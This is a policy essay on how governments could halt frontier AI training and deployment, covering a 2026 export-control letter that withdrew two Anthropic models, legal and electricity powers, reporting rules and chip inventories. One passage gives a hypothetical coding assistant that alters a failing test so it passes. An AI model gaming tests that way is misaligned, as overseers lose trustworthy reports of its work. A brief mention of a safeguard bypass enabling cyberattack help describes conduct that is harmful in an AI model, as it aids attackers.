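On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) described the practical effect as a global kill switch. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to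 comply and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Whoever was right, the episode shows that the US government can already take a leading model off the market in an evening if the developer cooperates.

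The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had needed to.

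Its legal basis was weaker than the speed suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

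The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) argues that it probably doesn't. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release. Mayer Brown notes that three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. It also points to a bill now in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce doesn't already have that power.

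The government's best reply is that access to a model may give away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude that version. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, calls the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

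Commerce could send similar letters to every American developer. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new deployments by frontier companies. The letters would not halt development, however, because a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff and keeps it there exports nothing. An order could bar foreign employees from handling the weights, which would slow a company that relied on those employees. Rozenshtein points out that such an order might also exclude the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government. The June shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic's systems could not verify users' nationality. A company that could verify it could keep serving Americans after receiving the same letter.

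### Emergency economic and production powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for US sanctions, reaches further in some respects. The Treasury has used it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that it is an even weaker basis for restricting a model, because the Act bars the government from controlling "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology doesn't fit well either, since it is meant to keep risky foreign products out of the United States. These powers also concern dealings with foreigners, whereas a halt would have to stop an American company from training a model for itself.

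The Defense Production Act of 1950 covers domestic industry, but Congress designed it to increase production. Presidents have used it to prioritise military orders and to direct materials and facilities towards national defence. A president might try to take control of AI chips on the same grounds and leave them idle. That would be a bold reading of a law about production, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would challenge it.

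### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues found no quick and lawful way for the government to make a utility disconnect a data centre, even though such an order seems legally simple. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, or anticipate a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, with disconnection from the grid as a weak fallback. Since many data centres have their own generators, the government would need an order against the operator as well as the utility.

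Recent decisions about electricity have not made disconnection easier. In October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan by PJM, a regional grid operator, to cut power to some large data centres when supplies ran short. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers During Shortfalls* (2026) notes that this left the matter largely to the states. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how the Trump administration applied laws meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration that interprets the law this broadly might also use it to disconnect a data centre, but the coal orders are hardly a precedent for that, since their purpose was to keep the power on.

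These findings matter less in some emergencies than in others. Colgan and colleagues chose to consider a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, and they accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A planned halt, by contrast, would target companies with known offices and executives, whom a court can threaten with penalties, and officials could prepare their case in advance. But a month in court could still give a developer with enough chips time to finish the run that the government wanted to stop.

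### Deciding when to use the power

Lawmakers also have to settle what would justify an order. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) complain that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when. The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who would use it but much less clear about when, because its definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any unintended goal that a system pursues outside testing. A coding assistant that altered a failing test instead of fixing the program might qualify. The requirement that the response be proportionate gives companies some protection, but they would have to obey an order before they could contest it.

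Fear of arbitrary orders is reasonable after the events of June. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export-control letter. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Days before the letter came, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a similar system, in which the government could block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

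Anthropic's leaked draft offers strong protection of that kind, but its test would be very hard to meet in time for a halt. The government would want to stop a training run because of what the finished model might do, but it would have little direct evidence of that until the run was over, and a judge might not accept that catastrophe was imminent. The people in charge of a kill switch might have to decide before they had all the information, as Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall, and they almost certainly would if the model were still being trained.

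A law could let officials order a halt when a condition they can check beforehand is met, such as a planned run above a compute threshold or an earlier model's results in a specified test. Orders could expire after 60 or 90 days unless Congress or a court renewed them, so that an official could act quickly but could not keep an industry closed alone. The law would also have to explicitly cover training, include developers with no outside customers, and apply to the whole industry at once. A short statute could do all this, and Congress could consider it without deciding that it was time for a halt.

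### Who would carry out the order

An order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism, and note that this may not be the model's developer. Colgan and colleagues set out who it could be at each stage of an emergency. The developer can shut down a model on its own servers, and the operator of a data centre can shut down the building. Cutting off a site's internet access involves several network companies, and cutting off its electricity involves a utility and a grid operator.

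These divisions could defeat the AI Kill Switch Act even in the kind of case it was meant for. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it and runs it in a rented data centre. The developer has no operational control over the adapted system or the hardware. The firm does, but the Act wouldn't apply to it because it probably earns far less than $500 million from the system. The data centre's operator could turn off the machines, but the Act doesn't cover operators that only rent out space. Unless the Secretary's rules required developers to keep control of the copies they license, the order would go to a company that couldn't carry it out. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

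In a halt, the government would have to decide who should receive the order at each large site. A developer may rent its chips from a cloud company, which may lease the building from somebody else. The cloud company is probably the best one to order, because it can cut off a customer who refuses to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials would need to know who owns the right mechanism, how to contact them, and how to verify the result. Officials cannot work this out for dozens of sites in an afternoon.

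The statute is therefore one of the easier parts of an off switch to postpone. Congress can pass a short law in days when it is frightened enough, and the June letter shows that an administration can at least stop deployments in the meantime. Waiting is risky, though, because a law written in a panic may give officials wider powers than anyone would grant them now. The law also wouldn't provide a list of the large data centres, the companies training models in them, and the people able to turn them off, so officials would have to compile one beforehand, starting with what companies already have to report.

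## Using the reporting rules governments already have

An official who ordered a halt tomorrow would need a list of companies and data centres, and would also need to know how many chips each training run was using and how far along it was. AI companies already have to report a good deal to governments, and more reporting laws take effect in January 2027. However, most of what companies have to report under these laws concerns safety policies and accidents.

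### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to creating a register of training runs. Under Articles 51 and 52, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak performance would pass the threshold in about three days. A company reserves that many chips long before it uses them, so its notice should arrive early in the run or before it starts.

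Developers must also keep technical documentation, including how much compute they used and how long training took. The Commission can demand this documentation and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

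The EU AI Act regulates what companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A company that kept a model for its own researchers might never have to notify anyone about it. When a company does have to give notice, it doesn't have to include the number of chips or the address of the data centre. Withdrawing a model from the market would have the same weakness as a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, since the company could go on training its next model.

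Governments can get the addresses of some data centres from reports required by the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. Operators must report every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to a European database each year. Five hundred kilowatts can power only a few hundred H100s, so the database should include almost every civilian site in the EU that a halt would need to cover. But it doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers, and most of the largest AI clusters are outside Europe.

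### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or have started to. They must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any risks they have assessed from using their models internally.

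New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as the California law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators dropped an earlier plan for outside audits.

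Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the California and New York laws. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* explains that from January 2027 those developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency and report incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 and describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard.

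In December 2026, only California's law is in force. The state laws will at least identify the main developers and give each a routine for dealing with officials. The summaries of internal use are the most relevant to a halt, because they concern models that the public may never see. But they describe the risks a company has found, which it can assess without telling the state where it trains its models or what it plans to train next.

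### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. If a public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, the company offering it must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies generally do this around the time of a public launch. The authorities want to control what models tell people, so the paperwork covers mainly training data and tests for forbidden content. Inspectors can ask how much training data a company used and where the data came from.

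The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model to automate its own research without filing anything under them. Officials may know much about China's big clusters through other channels, such as state funding and planning approvals, but a foreign government could not count on seeing that information.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

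The newest American rule does concern hardware, but its purpose is narrower. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule narrows the exemption Commerce's earlier opinions gave to cloud services, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

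The threshold is low, at roughly 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, and an H100 scores about 16,000. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several connected buildings.

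*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives data centres that already serve these customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An earlier rule, from January 2026, made exporters of certain chips to China give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

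Together these rules should give Commerce better information about Chinese companies' access to chips outside China, which would help if the United States were trying to enforce a halt abroad. They reveal almost nothing about an American company training a model at home on chips that never left the country. They also depend heavily on what exporters and data centres know about their customers, some of whom will lie.

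### The gaps

The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026 with what a halt order needs.

| | Who reports, and to whom | When | Number of chips | Location | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A halt order needs** | Everyone with a large cluster, to the authority ordering the halt | Before and during training | Yes | Yes | Yes, including planned runs |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers, to the European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing a run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | Yes, for models meant for the EU market |
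| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers, to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | At release, about every three months, and after incidents | No | No | No, only safety documents |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers, to the public and the Department of Financial Services | At release and after incidents | No | No | No, only safety documents |
| Illinois law (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Developers, to the public, the emergency agency and the attorney general | At release, at regular intervals, and after incidents | No | No | No, only safety documents and audits |
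| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Companies with public services, to the Cyberspace Administration | Around public launch | No | No | Training data only |
| US remote-access rule (in force) | Exporters and overseas data centres, to Commerce | Before a covered shipment or change of use | For covered chips | For covered chips | No |

Suppose an American company uses 500,000 H100s in Texas to train a model that only its own researchers will use. At 40 per cent of peak, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 58 days. The company probably wouldn't have to notify the European Commission, and it could start and finish the run between two of its quarterly summaries to California. The remote-access rule wouldn't apply because the company exports nothing. The company could obey every rule in the table, and officials in Washington might still not know about the run until it was in the news.

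The information that exists is also scattered. The Commission knows about some training runs, Commerce knows about some chips, and several state agencies will hold safety summaries. No government receives all of it, and much of it contains trade secrets that the recipient can't freely share.

### How the United States gained and lost a reporting rule

For about a year, the US government required most of the missing information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned training runs. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, had to report its location and total computing power. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose these requirements, and at the end of January 2024 the White House announced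 that the department had done so.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. Every quarter, companies would say whether they had a covered training run or cluster, or expected to have one within six months. BIS could send follow-up questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. Advance notice of training runs would have been especially useful in a halt, because stopping a run before it starts is much easier than finding one in progress.

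Under the proposal, a company with several separate clusters of 90,000 H100s still would not have had to report any of them as clusters, although it would have had to report a large enough training run on one. This gap was never tested in practice, because BIS had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

A duty that rests on an executive order can thus end within a day, and a published regulation may not be much safer. In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Four months later, under the new administration, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 regulation formally rescinded it. But that regulation also took effect on the day it was published, with public comments to follow. An administration that wants information about chips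 can therefore put a rule in place quickly, but it can't stop its successor from dropping the rule.

### Two attempts at a federal statute

A statute would be harder to undo. In December 2024, Republican Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee AI models that might help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Anyone who owned a data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would have had to report its location and owner.

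The bill also covered more of the supply chain than the state laws do. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to record their foreign customers' names and owners, and where those customers intended to use the product. They would also have had to identify and report any who might threaten national security. But these checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so an American laboratory renting chips from an American cloud company would not have appeared in the records.

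Romney's bill would have required developers to notify the office and submit test results before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The office could have prohibited the deployment, and anyone who knowingly defied the prohibition would have faced up to ten years in prison. Violations of the Act would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. This would have been a strong control on releases, but it would have come too late to stop training, and the bill didn't cover models that US users couldn't access. Congress's term ended two weeks after Romney introduced the bill, so its failure is little evidence of how hard the industry would have fought it.

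The main federal reporting bill is now the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would register with a new under secretary of commerce and send incident reports to the same official. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a risk framework and hire auditors. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest companies.

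The FRONTIER Act would improve on the state laws in a few respects. It counts a company as a frontier developer once the company has started training, so registration could identify a developer before its model was finished. It also counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, and has no general exception for testing like the one that limits incident reports under the AI Kill Switch Act. But the risk frameworks would cover matters such as cybersecurity and whether a model is safe to use internally, and would not give officials an inventory of chips or sites. The under secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

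The bill has not left committee. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws. At the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that no new bill text had followed. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu is writing his own testing and disclosure bill.

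### Asking for the records later

A government could decide that none of this is urgent because companies keep the records anyway. A developer has to know how many chips it has reserved, the cloud company bills for them, and the utility knows how much electricity the building uses. Officials could demand these records after deciding on a halt. If the number of companies were still close to BIS's estimate of 15, officials could start by phoning them.

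This is a good reply as far as large, law-abiding American companies are concerned. The 2023 order suggests that even a fairly ordinary process can produce its first reports in about three months, and a frightened government would move faster. But 90 days is long enough to train a new frontier model by most of the thresholds above, since 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

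The larger problem is that officials could not easily check the answers. A company facing a halt has a reason to leave a site off its list or to describe a training run as routine customer work. If it had reported its clusters every year, officials could compare the new list with the old ones and ask about any missing site. Without earlier reports, they would have to reconstruct the history from invoices and electricity bills, some held by foreign firms that officials could not compel to share them. Logs showing what the chips did months earlier may no longer exist, since a company can delete old logs unless a law requires it to keep them.

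Congress could deal with much of this by requiring companies to keep records of large training runs and report the location and size of their clusters once or twice a year. S. 5616 included part of that requirement, and the 2023 order included more of it. Such reports would cover only the chips that companies admit to having. Smugglers and their customers would not file them, so officials would need another way to find smuggled chips.

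## Finding the chips that have already been sold

If governments decided on a halt tomorrow, they could probably locate most of the world's AI chips within a few months, because a handful of American companies own most of them. The last few per cent would take much longer to find, and some might never be found. How dangerous those missing chips would be depends on how many there are and whether somebody has gathered them in one place.

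### How many chips there are and who owns them

No government keeps a worldwide count of AI chips. The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which bases them on chipmakers' revenue, analysts' reports and company disclosures. It counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100 counts as 2.3. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Probably only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because chips take weeks or months to install. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit or not yet connected.

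The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of findings updated in November 2026, puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the world would have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. That leaves up to a quarter for everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and AI developers that buy their own hardware.

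Most of the chips are also in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an estimate from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China. The US government could therefore start an inventory at home and cover most of the world's AI compute before negotiating with anyone.

A total in H100-equivalents can understate how much inference the chips can do, though. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is weak at arithmetic but has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than an H100 for inference. If a halt had to cover inference, officials would need to know which chip models each owner had.

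### Taking the inventory

Officials would have five main ways to find chips. Nobody has attempted a worldwide inventory, so the times in the table are guesses. They apply only if the governments concerned cooperate.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chipmakers and distributors | Nearly every chip sold, and its first buyer | Where the chip went next | Days to weeks |
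| Asset lists of server makers and cloud companies | Most of the chips that large companies own | Chips that a customer resold or diverted | Weeks |
| Declarations by owners | Smaller owners who obey the law | Owners who lie | About three months |
| Power and satellite data | Large sites, including undeclared ones | Small sites, and chips that nobody has switched on | Weeks for the largest sites, longer for doubtful ones |
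| Inspections | Whether declared chips are really there | Sites that nobody knows about | Months |

The chipmakers' records have to come first because they supply the total. Public estimates are too rough. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, so its figures couldn't show whether 1 per cent of the chips were missing. Sales records list actual shipments, and the shipment tracking that Barnett and colleagues describe would cover past sales as well as future ones. Huawei, the main Chinese manufacturer, would presumably share its records only if Beijing told it to.

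These records often don't show who ended up with the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Officials would have to trace each shipment from the assembler to the buyer, then ask the buyer which building the chips were in. This should be fairly quick for the five biggest owners, since they already keep lists of where their chips are.

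The method fails when the buyer on the invoice is a front. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. On paper, the servers went to a company outside China. Prosecutors say this company could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. An official with only Supermicro's sales records would have marked all the servers as found.

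Declarations would mainly help with the smaller owners, and the first ones could arrive about as quickly as the reports under the 2023 executive order. To encourage honesty, a government could promise not to punish owners for how they acquired their chips and threaten to confiscate any they failed to declare.

Power and satellite data can help locate chips without relying on anyone's honesty. *If Anyone Builds It* likens the electricity use of one advanced AI chip to that of an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city. Such a data centre needs large transmission lines, which are nearly always above ground, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Hiding the building in a mountain wouldn't hide the power supply. Diesel generators could replace the transmission lines, but powering 200,000 chips would take about 20 tank trucks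 of fuel every day.

This works best for very large sites, and even there the public evidence is patchy. Epoch AI's map of large data centres still covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because of limited coverage and the secrecy around China's computing infrastructure. Intelligence agencies can see more than either organisation, but a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show how many AI chips are inside, or whether there are any.

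Inspectors would have to visit a site to check that the listed servers are there, but they could check a random sample instead of counting everything. If a share *p* of the listed servers is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes none of the missing ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent missing, inspectors who sampled 300 servers would fail to detect it only about 5 per cent of the time. With 0.1 per cent missing, they would need to sample about 3,000 for the same confidence. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, so either sample is feasible.

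An inspection can show that chips are missing but not where they went. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for the remaining 50,000 or so, but nobody has publicly accounted for them.

### Smuggled chips

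American export controls have created a market for smuggled chips in China, and several researchers have tried to measure it. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China during 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on their work and estimated that the total had reached 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the total at the end of 2025 was 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

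Epoch AI calculated its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have been diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated the number of sellers in the Chinese market and multiplied by how much each one sells. These methods gave median estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Some of the same cases appear in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The adjustment for undetected smuggling is also largely a guess, since Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

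Still, an inventory based on sales records would probably miss a few per cent of the chips. That would matter less if China took part in the halt. Selling smuggled chips inside China isn't illegal, so their owners have had less reason to hide them from Chinese officials than from American ones, and Beijing might persuade many owners to declare them. If China stayed out, the smuggled chips would be only part of the problem. Chinese companies also have over a million H100-equivalents that they bought legally or that China made itself, and an inventory could record those chips but couldn't stop anybody from using them.

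### What the missing chips could do

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and an inventory misses 1 per cent of them. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each and 40 per cent utilisation, the 100,000 missing chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million for the end of 2025. The last column assumes the same ratio of power to computing as Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts.

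| World stock | Share missed | Chips missed | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Power needed on one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 290 days | 160 megawatts |
| 20 million | 0.1% | 20,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 4 years | 30 megawatts |
| 20 million | 1% | 200,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 310 megawatts |
| 20 million | 5% | 1 million | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 29 days | 1,600 megawatts |

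The largest training run listed in Epoch AI's key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though companies have probably completed larger runs without disclosing them. If an inventory missed 1 per cent of chips, the uncounted chips could exceed the Grok 4 total within 100 days; if it missed 0.1 per cent, they could match it in about two years. With a stock of 50 million, the same percentages would leave two and a half times as many chips uncounted.

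These figures describe the worst case, in which one developer controls all the missing chips and has connected them at a single site. Many smuggled chips seem to be scattered. Epoch AI cites a Chinese vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another who described a single order of 2,000. In 100 days, 2,000 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's reporting threshold. Decentralised training could let a developer combine such groups, but coordinating hundreds of them in secret would be much harder than running a single site.

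Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for processors are more worrying. Most of them seem to be newer models, and Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If they exist and are all in one place, they could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. An inventory meant to support a halt should therefore focus mainly on finding large groups of chips, even if that leaves many small groups uncounted.

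The largest groups are also the easiest to see. A hidden site with a million H100-equivalents would need more power than New Carlisle, and one with 200,000 would still need several hundred megawatts. A site with 20,000 to 50,000 would be much harder to spot, because it would need only 30 to 80 megawatts, which an ordinary large factory might also use. With 50,000, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over a year and a half. Analysts would have to look for such sites by combining power data with customs records, tips and intercepted messages, and some searches would fail.

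### Chips that report their own location

Officials could find the chips much more easily if the chips could report their locations. One method is to send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Beijing. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret identifying key into another machine.

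Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Data-centre operators would choose whether to install it, so a smuggler could decline. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips under export controls.

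It is meant to catch chips that are shipped to one country and turn up in another, so it would be of limited use in a halt. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where an export check would flag nothing. Inspectors would also need a chip's address, not just its country. And chips sold before the rule took effect would need an update that their owners might never install.

A halt between rivals would also require location checks that a government could not defeat on its own territory, and Barnett and colleagues give the secure hardware for such checks a low rating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, however, lists location among the things that parties could verify now or soon. It estimates that sophisticated checks on the chips themselves will take a few years to develop and install widely. It adds that a developer can get round any location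 check by renting data-centre capacity in another country. A government that wanted an inventory within the next year would therefore have to rely mainly on paperwork and visits.

### Whether waiting makes the job harder

Barnett and colleagues say that tracking AI hardware internationally "will only become more difficult if delayed". One reply is that most chips belong to a few companies that build enormous data centres, and that the chips are becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. It also finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

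The reply is right about most of the chips. Officials could ask five companies for their asset lists next year as easily as they could today, and a site with a million chips is easier to find than one with 100,000. But the share held by everyone outside the five largest owners fell only from 37 per cent in early 2024 to 29 per cent at the end of 2025, while the total at least tripled, so the amount they held more than doubled. Concentrated ownership also doesn't guarantee that the chips are in a few places, since one company can spread them over many buildings.

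If governments start recording new sales, growth in the number of chips would help them cover most of the stock quickly without tracing old sales. A chip registry would list the owner and location of each advanced chip from the day it left the factory, and owners would report any sale or move. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, chips registered when new would make up about 62 per cent of the total after one year and 85 per cent after two.

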